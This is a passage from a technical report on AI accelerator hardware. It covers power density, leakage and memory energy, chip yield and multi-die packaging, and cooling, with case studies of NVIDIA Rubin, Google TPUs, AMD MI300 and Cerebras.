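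Activity depends on the data as well as the program. Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory*, measured the power of 36 stacks of HBM2, an older generation of memory. Flipping every signal on one internal set of wires used 29.4% more power than holding the signals constant. They also designed a read pattern that flipped many bits in the parts of the memory that use the most power. It drew an average of 23.6% more power, and up to 35.4% more, than the most demanding test in the industry standard. Chip makers therefore need some margin in their power ratings for unfavourable data.

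Transistors also leak a little current when they are not switching. Leakage power is the voltage times this current, and the chip draws it even when idle. In *ReGate*, Xue and Huang (2025) estimated this static power using a simulator of TPU-like chips that they had checked against real hardware. It made up 30–72% of the energy the chips used while busy, depending on the workload and the chip generation. These shares include memory controllers and chip-to-chip links as well as the arithmetic units.

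### Why power density has risen

For about three decades, engineers could shrink transistors without making chips hotter. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. If every dimension of a transistor shrinks by a factor *k*, its capacitance falls by *k*, the voltage can fall by *k*, and the clock can rise by *k*. Each transistor's power is then multiplied by (1/*k*) × (1/*k*²) × *k* = 1/*k*². Since *k*² times as many transistors fit into each square millimetre, power per square millimetre stays the same. With *k* = 1.4, a typical step between generations, a chip of the same size had twice the transistors and a 40% faster clock for the same power.

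This "Dennard scaling" ended around 2004, according to Jouppi. To stay fast at a lower supply voltage, a transistor needs a lower threshold voltage, the voltage at which it turns on. But leakage grows about tenfold for each 0.1 V reduction in the threshold, so supply voltages stopped falling in step with transistor size. If the voltage stays fixed while the dimensions shrink and the clock rises as before, each transistor's power no longer falls, and power per square millimetre doubles with each step. Even with a fixed clock, power density rises by 40% with each step. Jouppi expects it to keep increasing every year until engineers can no longer shrink transistors.

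Accelerators have followed this pattern. NVIDIA's V100 drew at most 0.37 W per square millimetre of compute die in 2017, and Rubin draws up to about 1.4 W at its higher power setting. Both figures count the power of the whole package, including memory, so the power density of the logic alone is lower.

### Two slow dies or one fast one

Suppose a designer replaces one die with two identical ones and runs both at 80% of the original voltage and 75% of the original clock. Together they use 2 × 0.8² × 0.75 = 0.96 of the original switching power, so silicon area per watt roughly doubles. Their throughput is 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 times the original, so they do 56% more work per joule.

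The buyer pays for two dies but gets the throughput of one and a half, so each unit of throughput takes a third more silicon. More silicon per watt therefore improves energy efficiency but raises capital cost.

The table extends the example to other voltages. It uses a common approximation in which the clock is proportional to (*V* − *V*t)^1.3 / *V*, where *V*t is the threshold voltage, here 0.3 V. The normal supply is 0.8 V.

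| Voltage, relative to normal | Clock | Dies that fit in the same switching power | Throughput per watt, without leakage | Throughput per watt, with leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 89% | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 80% | 76% | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 70% | 61% | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 44% | 6.3 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 25% | 16 | 4.0 | 1.3 |

The last column assumes that leakage is 30% of a die's power at normal voltage and that the leakage current stays constant. Throughput per watt then peaks at around 60% of normal voltage. Below that, each operation takes so long that the extra leakage energy outweighs the saving in switching energy. Real leakage current falls somewhat with voltage, so the column probably understates the gain from lowering the voltage. But if static power were 72% of the total, the top of Xue and Huang's range, running at 80% voltage would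 improve throughput per watt by only about 6%.

SRAM may stop working before the voltage gets that low. An SRAM cell holds its bit through a balance between a few tiny transistors, and at low voltage random differences between them can upset that balance. *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (2020) reports how many cells returned the wrong bit in 32 small SRAM arrays on a 14 nm AI chip as the voltage was lowered. A chip that must give exact answers has to stay above the voltage at which such errors begin, unless its SRAM has a separate supply.

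The simple example leaves out the power that two dies use to exchange data. *RPU* (Adiletta, Wei and Brooks, 2026) uses a figure of 0.25 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule) per bit for a short link inside a package. At that rate, a link carrying 10 TB/s would draw 20 W, which is small for an accelerator that needs more than a kilowatt.

Delivering the power may be harder. Current is power divided by voltage, so the two slower dies together need 20% more current than the single fast one (0.96/0.8). Heat lost in the same power wiring grows with the square of the current, so it would rise by 44%. I-Connect007, an electronics trade publication, lists high current at low voltage among the main difficulties in designing AI packages.

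Rubin's two power settings let operators make a similar trade. The CS-3 from Cerebras, a processor made from an entire silicon wafer, is a more extreme case. In *The xPU-athalon*, Golden, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculate from specifications that it needs 54% as much power as NVIDIA's H100 for the same peak FLOPS. Their area figures imply that it has about 1.6 times as much silicon per watt as the H100.

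The CS-3 also saves energy by keeping its working data in SRAM instead of HBM, so its efficiency doesn't show how much low-voltage design helps on its own. Golden and colleagues also found that three specialised accelerators, including Cerebras's, had 10–60% higher idle power than NVIDIA's and AMD's GPUs. The efficiency of these specialised accelerators therefore depends on keeping them in use.

### The energy cost of moving data

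Fetching a number from memory can take far more energy than doing arithmetic with it. The table gives the approximate energy needed to handle one 16-bit number.

| Step | At 45 nm, an older process | Recent hardware |
|---|---|---|
| One arithmetic operation | 0.6 pJ (integer multiplication) | 1 pJ (BF16, with overheads) |
| SRAM read | 8–11 pJ | 3–9 pJ |
| Transfer between dies in a package | n/a | 4 pJ |
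| DRAM read | 640 pJ (ordinary DRAM) | 55–110 pJ (HBM3E) |

The older figures come from *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era* (2016). The recent arithmetic figure comes from Adiletta and colleagues, who measured a whole H100 during large matrix multiplications. It is higher than the older arithmetic figure because it includes control circuits, SRAM reads and leakage.

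The recent SRAM range, 3–9 pJ for small arrays, is an estimate. Google found that SRAM access became only 1.3 to 2.4 times more efficient between 45 nm and 7 nm, according to a summary by Cadence, a maker of chip-design software. The estimate divides the older figures by these factors. Reading from the far side of a large die takes more energy because the data travels along longer wires.

HBM has two figures because estimates differ. Adiletta and colleagues cite 3.44 pJ per bit for HBM3E. In a read-heavy test by Olgun and colleagues on three H200 GPUs, the memory drew an average of 248 W at about 4.5 TB/s, or 6.9 pJ per bit. The measured figure is higher, probably because it includes standby power and refresh, the regular rewriting that stops DRAM from losing its contents.

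Smaller transistors have done little to reduce the energy of an ordinary DRAM access, because much of it goes into driving long wires. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) gives 1,300 pJ per access at both 45 nm and 7 nm, while the energy of an FP32 operation fell from 3.7 to 1.3 pJ. HBM reduced the energy of memory access by putting the memory inside the package. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, reading DRAM takes about 100 times as much energy per byte as reading on-chip memory. That is close to the older figures in the table, but reading HBM takes closer to 10 or 20 times as much as reading a small SRAM array.

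With these energies, each 16-bit number read from HBM must be used in 55 to 110 operations before the arithmetic uses as much energy as the read. A large matrix multiplication can easily reuse each number that many times. But when a model writes an answer for one user, each time a weight is read it is used in only one multiplication and one addition. These use about 2 pJ, so more than 95% of the energy is spent reading the weight.

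### How much power does the memory take?

Rubin's 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth is 176 trillion bits per second. At 4 pJ per bit, the memory draws about 700 W at full speed, or 30% of the chip's 2.3 kW.

The true maximum could be higher. Olgun and colleagues projected 6.2–6.7 pJ per bit for HBM4, the memory used in Rubin. At Rubin's 22 TB/s, that would be 1.1–1.2 kW, about half the package's power. They had no public measurements of HBM4, so they scaled up their model of older memory. They also stopped at 8 gigabits per second per data pin, whereas Rubin needs almost 11 to reach its bandwidth. In their model, energy per bit rises with speed, although manufacturing improvements could offset this.

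The higher estimate is probably more accurate for sustained reading at full speed, because the model behind it predicted the H200's memory power to within about 5%. Many real workloads use much less. In a test with a 70-billion-weight language model, Adiletta and colleagues found that H100s used only 32% of their peak bandwidth while writing answers.

Logic area per watt fell from Blackwell Ultra to Rubin partly because some of the extra power went to memory traffic rather than to running the logic faster. Memory bandwidth rose from 8 to 22 TB/s, which would add about 450 W at 4 pJ per bit, or half of the 900 W increase in maximum power.

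### Dark silicon

Since Dennard scaling ended, chips have often contained more transistors than their power limit allows to run at full speed together. Engineers call the part that must stay idle "dark silicon". In an accelerator, the dark part changes with the task. Matrix units are busy during prefill, when a model processes the prompt, while memory is the bottleneck during decode, when it generates the answer.

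Adiletta and colleagues measured H100s using 90% of TDP in prefill but only 34% in decode. Golden and colleagues measured 45–60% for NVIDIA's GPUs in decode and 75–100% for AMD's MI300, Cerebras and SambaNova. The NVIDIA figures may differ because the tests used different models and batch sizes. Either way, a site that reserves full TDP for every NVIDIA GPU leaves much of its power unused during decode.

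Idle circuits still take up area and leak current. In Xue and Huang's simulations, the vector units were busy less than 60% of the time in every workload. They use power gating, in which an extra transistor cuts an idle block off from its power supply. Switching takes time and energy, so gating only helps when the block stays idle for long enough. In their design, the hardware gates individual cells of the matrix unit as data moves through it, while the compiler decides when to switch off vector units and unused SRAM. This saved 8.5–32.8% of the energy, 15.5% on average, and added less than 3.3% to the chip's area. The saving is in average energy use, so the chip's TDP wouldn't necessarily fall by as much.

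Another solution is to build separate chips for different work. ServeTheHome reports that Google split its TPU into the 8t for training and the 8i for serving, and that one reason was the area and power dark silicon takes up. Adiletta and colleagues propose a chip only for decode that gives 70–80% of its power to memory interfaces, compared with 30–40% in current accelerators. In simulations, it had more than twice the bandwidth of a GPU at the same TDP.

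Dark silicon makes area per watt harder to interpret. A chip may have a lot of silicon per watt because it runs efficiently at a low voltage, or because much of it is idle.

### Heat density and liquid cooling

Almost all the electricity that enters a package leaves as heat, through a surface not much larger than the dies. The temperature difference between the die and the coolant equals the power times the thermal resistance of the path between them. If the cooling air is at 35 °C and the die must stay below 85 °C, that resistance can be up to 0.17 °C per watt for a 300 W chip. For a 2,300 W chip, the limit is 0.022 °C per watt, about an eighth as much.

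I-Connect007 reports that leading AI packages are approaching or exceeding a TDP of 1,000 W, which is beyond the practical limits of conventional air cooling. Most replacements use a cold plate, a metal block on top of the package with channels for liquid. Water carries about 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air for each degree it warms. Removing 2.3 kW with a coolant that warms by 10 °C takes about 3.3 litres of water per minute, or more than 11,000 litres of air per minute.

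The average heat per square millimetre understates the problem because some parts of a die get much hotter than others, and these hotspots move as the workload changes. The logic also heats the HBM beside it, which is a type of DRAM and loses its charge faster when hot. Large temperature differences put mechanical stress on the dies and solder joints.

Google adopted liquid cooling early, partly to fit more chips into each rack. TPU v2 was air-cooled, but every training TPU since v3 in 2018 has used liquid. Jouppi's slides show that a v3 pod had four times as many chips as a v2 pod in twice as many racks. Jouppi and colleagues put the v3 pod's TDP at 5.6 times the v2 pod's, so each rack had to remove about 2.8 times as much heat. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* reports that the eighth generation is also water-cooled.

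Better cooling does little to increase the silicon that one watt can power. It reduces transistor leakage a little and may reduce the power a site needs for fans, but its main effect is to let designers put more watts into the same silicon, as NVIDIA did with Rubin, which lowers the area per watt. Higher power per chip makes sense for a buyer who finds chips harder to get than electricity, but a buyer with plenty of chips and a fixed grid connection would do better with a lower power setting.

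### TPU 8i Max: twice the silicon in the same rack space

In November 2026, Google announced TPU 8i Max, a denser version of its TPU 8i serving chip (Vahdat, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*). It puts two TPU 8i chips on one package, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security*. Google Cloud advertises double the compute, SRAM and HBM bandwidth, and "twice the silicon within the existing rack footprint". Doubling TPU 8i's figures gives about 20 PFLOPS of FP4 compute, 768 MB of SRAM and 17.2 TB/s of HBM bandwidth.

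The rack claim concerns floor space, and Google gives no power figure with it. If a rack with twice the silicon also draws twice the power, a site with a fixed grid connection can run only half as many racks, so its total silicon stays the same. Google has not published the chip's TDP, cooling requirements or HBM capacity. Reading memory at 17.2 TB/s would alone take about 550 W at 4 pJ per bit.

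Google doesn't say how large its advertised gain in computing power per watt is, or which watts it counts. The gain probably doesn't come from running more silicon at a lower voltage, because throughput doubled with the silicon, whereas the two slower dies in the earlier example had only 1.5 times the throughput of one fast die. The doubling implies an unchanged clock and probably a similar voltage, so silicon area per watt of chip power is likely to be about the same as TPU 8i's.

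The gain could instead come from sharing equipment around the chips. Suppose each TPU 8i drew 1,000 W and needed another 300 W for its share of the host processor and network. Two separate chips would need 2,600 W. If the pair could share a single 300 W allowance, they would need 2,300 W and do 13% more work per watt of total power. Google has not said which host or network TPU 8i Max will use, so the size of any saving is unknown.

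## Why are accelerators built from several dies, and how large can a package get?

Large accelerators contain several dies mainly because a lithography machine cannot print a die bigger than about 858 mm², known as the reticle limit. NVIDIA came close to that limit in 2017, so any further growth in a GPU's logic area had to come from a second die. Smaller dies also lose less silicon to manufacturing defects, but this matters less for accelerators than for many other chips, because accelerators are built from repeated units and can include spares. The largest packages in volume production now cover about 5.5 times the reticle limit. Larger packages are more likely to bend as they heat and cool, and analysts report that NVIDIA dropped a four-die design in 2026 partly for that reason.

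Adding dies to a package does not by itself raise content per watt, because each die needs power too. But it can save energy by shortening the links between dies. The link between Blackwell's two dies runs at 10 TB/s. At that speed, a link inside a package can draw as little as 20 W, while a link between packages would draw about 400 W at a typical 5 pJ per bit.

### The reticle limit

A lithography machine prints each layer of a chip by projecting a pattern from a plate called a reticle onto the wafer, shrinking it fourfold. The printed image measures at most 26 × 33 mm, or 858 mm². The machine then moves along the wafer and prints the same pattern again. A larger die would span neighbouring exposures, and their fine wiring would have to line up to within a few nanometres. Chip makers almost never attempt this for logic.

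Manufacturers usually quote package sizes in reticles, but they don't all use the same figure for one reticle. TSMC's *2024 Annual Report* uses about 830 mm², which makes a 5.5-reticle package about 4,600 mm². At the full 858 mm², it would be about 4,700 mm². The reticle limit may also shrink. The newest lithography machines, known as High-NA, print finer details but expose only half the area, or 429 mm². A company that used them for an 858 mm² die would have to join two exposures or split the design.

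### Yield, die size and spare units

Yield is the share of dies that work. The simplest model assumes that fatal defects land on the wafer at random, so the chance that a die has none is

*Y* = e^(−*A* × *D*)

where *A* is the die's area in cm² and *D* is the number of defects per cm². The product *A* × *D* is the average number of defects per die. The table assumes 0.1 defects per cm².

| Die area | Average defects per die | Yield |
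|---|---|---|
| 1 cm² | 0.1 | 90% |
| 4 cm² | 0.4 | 67% |
| 8 cm² (close to the reticle limit) | 0.8 | 45% |
| 16 cm² (too large to print) | 1.6 | 20% |

A standard 300 mm wafer fits about 65 whole dies of 8 cm², of which 29 would work. It could also fit about 143 dies of 4 cm², of which 96 would work, enough for 48 pairs. Splitting the design in half therefore gives about 65% more usable silicon per wafer. Most of the gain comes from yield, and the rest from fitting more small dies around the wafer's round edge. Real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies untouched. A common correction for this raises the yield of the 8 cm² die from 45% to 49%.

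Blackwell gets no such gain, because NVIDIA joined two dies that were each close to the reticle limit. Each die has the same 45% chance of being defect-free as a single-die GPU of that size. Testing the dies before assembly prevents further losses. If NVIDIA paired untested dies, only 20% of packages (0.45²) would have two defect-free dies, the same yield as a hypothetical 16 cm² die.

Spare units improve these figures a lot. Suppose three quarters of an 8 cm² die consists of repeated blocks, and the manufacturer can switch off any defective block. Only defects in the remaining 2 cm² are then fatal, so the yield rises from 45% to 82%. Splitting this die in half would raise the yield only to 90%. A designer with plenty of spares therefore has less reason to use small dies, which helps explain why NVIDIA keeps making very large ones.

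Defects alone require few spares. The same die would average 0.6 defects in its repeated blocks, so three spares would be enough more than 99% of the time. Chu and colleagues report that Vera, the processor that accompanies Rubin, has 91 cores on a reticle-sized die, of which NVIDIA uses 88. But Rubin appears to have about 12 spare multiprocessors per die. NVIDIA may use the extras to avoid blocks that work but run slowly or leak too much current, or its defect density may be higher than 0.1.

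### Interposers, bridges and stacks

TSMC's original way of joining large dies, CoWoS-S, uses a full silicon interposer. TSMC makes the interposer from a silicon wafer with layers of wiring but no working transistors. Copper-filled vertical holes carry power and signals through the wafer. TSMC places tested logic dies and memory stacks face down on the wafer, where solder bumps about 40 µm apart connect them to the wiring. It then fills the gaps with resin, grinds the back of the wafer until the copper shows, cuts out each interposer and solders it to a substrate.

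The wires on a silicon interposer can be as narrow as 0.4 µm, with gaps of the same width, so each layer fits about 1,250 wires per millimetre of die edge. These wires are still much coarser than those on a logic die, so TSMC can join neighbouring exposures to make interposers larger than the reticle limit. TSMC says its CoWoS-S interposers grew from 1.0 to 3.3 reticles in a decade. TechPowerUp lists four memory stacks on a 1.5-reticle interposer in 2016 and eight on a 3.3-reticle one in 2025.

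Larger thin silicon interposers crack more easily, and few of them fit on a round wafer. Only about ten square interposers, each with the area of 5.5 reticles, fit on a 300 mm wafer, and together they would cover two thirds of it.

TSMC has therefore shifted its development to CoWoS-L, the version used for Blackwell and Rubin. Its interposer is a wiring layer containing separate pieces of silicon, which carry the many connections between neighbouring dies, as heise online's *TSMC* explains. The rest is mostly organic material, which is cheaper and less brittle than silicon but has coarser wiring. One organic interposer has wires 2 µm wide with 2 µm gaps, according to the SemiAnalysis conference report *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026). That is about 250 wires per millimetre in each layer,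 a fifth as many as on silicon.

Intel's rival method, EMIB, puts the silicon bridges in the substrate and needs no interposer. The bumps are 45 µm apart in one of Intel's current server processors. Ahmad and colleagues report that Intel has validated a spacing of about 36 µm and is testing 25 µm. Below that, each bump contains so little solder that short circuits and broken connections become much more likely. The latest version, EMIB-T, sends power straight up through the bridge instead of around it. Intel says this cuts the voltage lost on the way to the dies by 68–80%, which matters for chips that need very high currents.

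Hybrid bonding joins vertically stacked dies without solder. Each die has copper pads set into an insulating layer, and the manufacturer polishes the faces to be joined until they are extremely flat. The insulators stick together when they touch, and heating then makes the copper pads expand and fuse. AMD's accelerators use pads 9 µm apart, which gives about 12,000 connections per square millimetre.

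| | Full silicon interposer | Silicon bridges | Hybrid-bonded stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacing of connections | About 40 µm | 45 µm in Intel products, 25 µm in tests | About 9 µm |
| Connections per mm² | About 600 | 500–1,600 | About 12,000 |
| Size limit so far | 3.3 reticles | 5.5 reticles in volume production | One reticle for each die in the stack |
| Path of the heat | Straight up from each die | Straight up from each die | From the lower die through the upper one |

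Heat is the main drawback of stacking. Two stacked dies share the cooled surface of one, half of what they would have side by side. Ahmad and colleagues describe a TSMC test in which heaters stood in for four large logic dies. A conventional lid and cold plate removed 1.9–2.3 kW at 1–2 litres of water per minute, or up to about 1.7 W per square millimetre of heated area. Stacking one Rubin compute die on another would produce around 2.8 W per square millimetre at the higher power setting, if all the package's power is assigned to the compute dies.

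TSMC also tested tiny silicon pillars on the backs of the dies, with water flowing between them. This removed 5.3 kW of heat at a flow of 8 litres per minute, or about 3.9 W per square millimetre. Stacks of hot logic may therefore be possible, but they need much more elaborate cooling than today's packages.

### Blackwell, Rubin and separate I/O dies

Blackwell's two dies exchange data at 10 TB/s over a link that NVIDIA calls NV-HBI. Each die connects directly to half of the memory, so if a program spreads its data evenly, each die fetches half of what it needs from the other die's memory. At Blackwell's full memory bandwidth of 8 TB/s, 4 TB/s would cross the link, which is less than half of the link's capacity. Data from the other die's memory still takes longer to arrive.

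Mujtaba (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Rubin GPUs Bring 10x Increase in Agentic AI Performance Versus Blackwell* that Rubin also uses NV-HBI. With Rubin's 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth, the same program would send 11 TB/s between the dies, slightly more than Blackwell's link can carry. Faster memory therefore also requires faster links inside the package.

Rubin also puts its external connections on separate I/O dies. Chu and colleagues describe two, at opposite ends of the package. The smaller connects to the Vera processor at 1.8 TB/s, and the larger connects to other GPUs through NVLink. The circuits that drive these links shrink very little on newer processes, so putting them on an advanced die wastes expensive silicon. An analyst quoted in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Rubin GPU, Vera CPU rumors* expected the I/O die to use N5B, an older TSMC process, and the compute dies to use N3P.

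The same analyst put the Rubin package at about 4 reticles, or about 3,300 mm², compared with 3.3 reticles for Blackwell. NVIDIA has not published the size of Rubin's I/O dies, but the package size gives a rough upper limit. The compute dies take up 1,600 mm², and eight memory stacks of roughly 120 mm² each take up about 960 mm². That leaves about 750 mm² for the I/O dies and all the gaps, well below the 1,000 mm² of I/O dies that Rubin would need to match Blackwell Ultra's logic area per watt at 2.3 kW.

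### Small dies on base dies: AMD's approach

AMD's MI300X, released in 2023, has eight compute dies of about 115 mm² each, stacked on four base dies of about 370 mm² each. The base dies contain cache, memory controllers and external links, and sit on a silicon interposer next to eight stacks of HBM. At 0.1 defects per cm², 89% of the compute dies would have no defects. AMD uses only 38 of the 40 compute units on each die, so it can also sell many of the dies that do have defects.

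The compute dies are on top, close to the cold plate, because they produce most of the heat. They use a newer process than the base dies, so AMD pays for the most expensive silicon only where it helps most. AMD reused the compute die in the MI300A, which replaces two of the eight compute dies with three CPU dies.

AMD moved towards larger dies in its next series. The MI350 chips still have eight compute dies, but only two base dies, joined by a 5.5 TB/s link. Moving data around the package takes less energy because the data crosses fewer boundaries between dies. AMD also switches off more units than before, 4 out of 36 on each compute die.

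For a stacked package, silicon per watt depends on whether the base dies are counted. The MI300X, which has a maximum power of 750 W, has 1.2 mm² of logic per watt if only its compute dies are counted, the same as NVIDIA's H100. Including the base dies raises this to 3.2 mm². The larger figure is the fairer comparison because the H100 has its cache and memory controllers on its main die, although much of the MI300X's additional silicon is made on an older and cheaper process.

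### Ironwood's two halves

Google took a simpler approach with its Ironwood TPU, which has two compute dies side by side. Each die has its own matrix and vector units, two SparseCores and half of the memory. The link between the dies is about six times as fast as the TPU's connection to other chips along one direction of its network.

Google presents its two dies to software as separate devices, whereas NVIDIA presents its pair as one GPU. Google's compiler already divides work between thousands of chips, so dividing it between two dies adds little difficulty. The link between the dies can then be slower than NVIDIA's, because most data stays with the die that uses it. The drawback is that a program has direct access to 96 GiB of memory with each die instead of a single pool of 192 GiB.

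### The perimeter problem

Dies placed side by side connect along their edges, and a die's perimeter grows more slowly than its area. If the area grows by a factor of *X* and the shape stays the same, the perimeter grows only by √*X*, so a die with four times the area has four times the room for arithmetic but only twice the edge for memory and links. *FengHuang* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft Research proposal for a different memory system, describes this as one of three structural limits on current accelerators, alongside heat and interposer size.

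The table shows the effect for dies of the maximum size, 26 × 33 mm. The paired dies touch along their 33 mm sides, and the four dies form a two-by-two block. The last row is for Cerebras's wafer-sized processor.

| Arrangement | Area | Outer edge | Edge per 100 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| One die | 858 mm² | 118 mm | 13.8 mm |
| Two dies | 1,716 mm² | 170 mm | 9.9 mm |
| Four dies | 3,432 mm² | 236 mm | 6.9 mm |
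| Cerebras wafer | 46,225 mm² | 860 mm | 1.9 mm |

A memory stack is about 11 mm wide. Eight stacks around a pair of dies take up 88 mm of edge and leave 82 mm for everything else, or 41 mm per die. Sixteen stacks around four dies take up 176 mm and leave only 60 mm, or 15 mm per die. Doubling both compute and memory therefore cuts the edge available for links to other packages by more than a quarter, though twice as much compute depends on those links. A long row of four dies would have more edge than a square block, but would bend more easily.

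Engineers can compensate by sending more data across each millimetre of perimeter. Rubin has the same number of stacks as Blackwell and about the same die area, but 2.75 times the advertised peak memory bandwidth. The perimeter rule limits how fast bandwidth can grow from adding stacks, but faster interfaces have so far provided much of the increase. Memory interfaces also take up die area. Ahmad and colleagues estimate that these interfaces and related logic occupy about 16% of Rubin's GPU die area.

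Some of that circuitry could move into the memory stack. Marvell, which designs custom chips, claims that its version of HBM cuts the area this circuitry takes up on the accelerator by about 60%. The same cut would free roughly 150 mm² of compute die on Rubin.

Vertical connections can cover the whole face of a die, not just its edge. At AMD's 9 µm spacing, an 800 mm² face has room for about 10 million connections, although many must carry power.

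Li and colleagues would instead move most of the memory out of the package and let several accelerators share it through a separate chip. In their simulations, four GPUs with this shared memory matched or outperformed eight ordinary H200s when running large language models. Nobody has built the system, and its performance depends on software fetching data early enough to hide the longer delay in reaching the shared memory.

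### One die, or a whole wafer

Cerebras avoids joining separate dies by leaving the wafer in one piece. TSMC prints the same pattern across it in the usual way, then adds wires across the gaps where it would normally cut the wafer. The resulting WSE-3 processor has 46,225 mm² of silicon, more than 50 reticles.

At 0.1 defects per cm², each wafer would have 46 defects on average, and the chance of a wafer having none would be about one in 10²⁰. Cerebras can still use the wafers for its WSE-3 because it divides the silicon into about 970,000 cores and needs only 900,000 of them. Each core covers about 0.05 mm², so a typical defect disables very little silicon, and the network routes data around the disabled core.

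The wafer has about a seventh as much edge per unit of area as a single large die, so memory stacks around it could supply data to only a small part of its arithmetic units. Cerebras relies on 44 GB of SRAM on the wafer instead. Another approach uses the wafer only as a carrier for separate, tested dies. heise online describes a TSMC design with 16 compute dies and 64 memory components, and TrendForce's *Wafer-Level Packaging Showdown* (2025) names Tesla and Cerebras as companies pursuing wafer-scale integration.

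At the other extreme, the LP30, which Groq designed and NVIDIA is bringing to market, is a single die close to the reticle limit. It has 500 MB of SRAM and no HBM, so it needs neither an interposer nor bridges. In *Nvidia*, a SemiAnalysis report, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) point out that NVIDIA can make more of these chips without drawing on its scarce supplies of memory and TSMC 3 nm wafers, but they expect the next version to use an interposer.

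### Warping and assembly losses

Large packages warp because their materials expand by different amounts when heated. A typical organic substrate expands about five times as much as silicon per degree. The solder sets at more than 200 °C, and as the package cools, the substrate shrinks more than the dies above it and bends them. For a given curvature, the gap at the edges grows with the square of the package's length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the gap. Solder bumps only a few hundredths of a millimetre high can bridge only a small gap.

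Rubin already needs more mechanical support than Blackwell did. Chu and colleagues report that NVIDIA added a metal stiffener and divided the lid into two parts. Intel showed a test package 240 mm on each side, the area of about 67 reticles, at the 2026 packaging conference covered by Ahmad and colleagues. However, the sample at its booth was severely warped.

Each additional part also adds a chance that assembly will fail. TSMC reports yields above 98% for its 5.5-reticle packages, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium* (2026). In August, TrendForce's *TSMC's 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026) quoted up to 99% for some products. Both figures are TSMC's own and cover only assembly, not losses on the dies.

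If a package with 12 parts, like Rubin, has an assembly yield of 98%, a package with 24 similar parts would have a yield of about 96% (0.98²), provided each part fails independently. Each failure would also waste twice as much good silicon. These losses would be expensive but probably wouldn't rule out a package with four compute dies. Warping can lower the yield much further, because it affects many connections at once and grows with the size of the package.

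### The four-die Rubin Ultra

NVIDIA announced Rubin Ultra in March 2025 as a package of four reticle-sized compute dies with 16 stacks of HBM4E, a faster version of HBM4. It was due in the second half of 2027, with 1 TB of memory and 100 PFLOPS of FP4. With twice as many compute dies and memory stacks as Rubin, the package would have been far larger than any that TSMC now makes in volume.

A year later, TrendForce's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026) relayed a claim by the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times that chip-production plans were for a smaller, two-die design. Four dies would have needed about 7.5–8 reticles, which would have greatly lowered yield and greatly raised costs.

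On 30 June 2026, SemiAnalysis wrote that NVIDIA had cancelled the four-die Rubin Ultra about three months after presenting it again at its GTC conference. The reported reason was concern about manufacturing (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*). *曝英伟达4芯片Rubin Ultra“发布仅三个月后就遭取消”引热议* (龙), a Chinese news report, cites another research firm's explanation that the substrate bent in several directions when the dies were arranged two by two, so the compute dies could not make full contact. It also records readers' objections that the news was three months old and that SemiAnalysis was biased against NVIDIA.

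The two-die version of Rubin Ultra is an analysts' claim that NVIDIA has not confirmed, though it is plausible because separate reports from Taiwan and SemiAnalysis agree on it. In early July, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) relayed a related SemiAnalysis claim that the new Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra would slip to 2028. NVIDIA said later that month that "our roadmap is intact" (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*), but it did not address the reported delay or settle how many dies Rubin Ultra will have.

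SemiAnalysis says that the new Rubin Ultra has half the size and half the performance of the original, but Wccftech reports that NVIDIA would keep the promised performance by placing more two-die packages on each board.

Both could be right, because they may be counting different things. Patel and colleagues describe an early Kyber rack with 72 blades of two GPUs each and a later prototype with 36 blades of four, so both designs have 144 packages. If the early design used four-die packages and the later one used two-die packages, each blade would have eight dies in both designs, but the rack's total would fall from 576 dies to 288.

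The change should affect silicon and memory per watt much less than silicon and memory per package. Half a package has half the silicon and memory but needs roughly half the power, so a site with a fixed power supply could buy twice as many packages and end up with about the same silicon. The main loss is in communication, because data that would have crossed a short link inside the package must now travel between packages. On the current Rubin, the links between packages carry 3.6 TB/s in total, about a third of the 10 TB/s that Blackwell's two dies can already exchange.

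## How does stacked memory work, and why does it take most of the silicon?

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is fast mainly because it is wide. One HBM4 stack sends 2,048 bits to the processor at a time, while an ordinary memory module sends 64. HBM takes up most of a package's silicon because language models need hundreds of gigabytes close to the processor, and a DRAM die of about 120 mm² holds only 3 GB. Rubin's 96 DRAM dies and the eight base dies beneath them have about eight times the total area of its two compute dies. From V100 to Rubin at 2.3 kW, logic area per watt of chip power fell by 74%, but total silicon area per watt, including memory, fell by only about 30–40%.

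### Inside a stack

An HBM4 stack has 4 to 16 DRAM dies on top of a base die. The DRAM dies store the data, and the base die contains the circuits that drive the wires to the processor. Copper columns called through-silicon vias carry power and data up and down the stack.

Manufacturers make these vias in much the same way as the copper-filled holes in a silicon interposer. A typical via is 5 µm wide and 50 µm deep, according to Silicon Almanac's *Chips on chips*, so manufacturers have to grind away most of a 775 µm wafer to expose the via's far end. A small bump with a solder cap then connects the via to the next die.

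ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes an HBM4 stack from SK hynix, a Korean memory maker. The stack has more than 20,000 vias and 16,148 bumps under the base die, in a footprint of 12.8 × 11 mm.

Each stack works like many small memories side by side. The HBM4 standard from JEDEC, the industry's standards body, splits the interface into 32 independent channels, twice as many as in HBM3. A DRAM array takes tens of nanoseconds to return data, so the processor sends requests to many channels at once to keep data moving over the wires.

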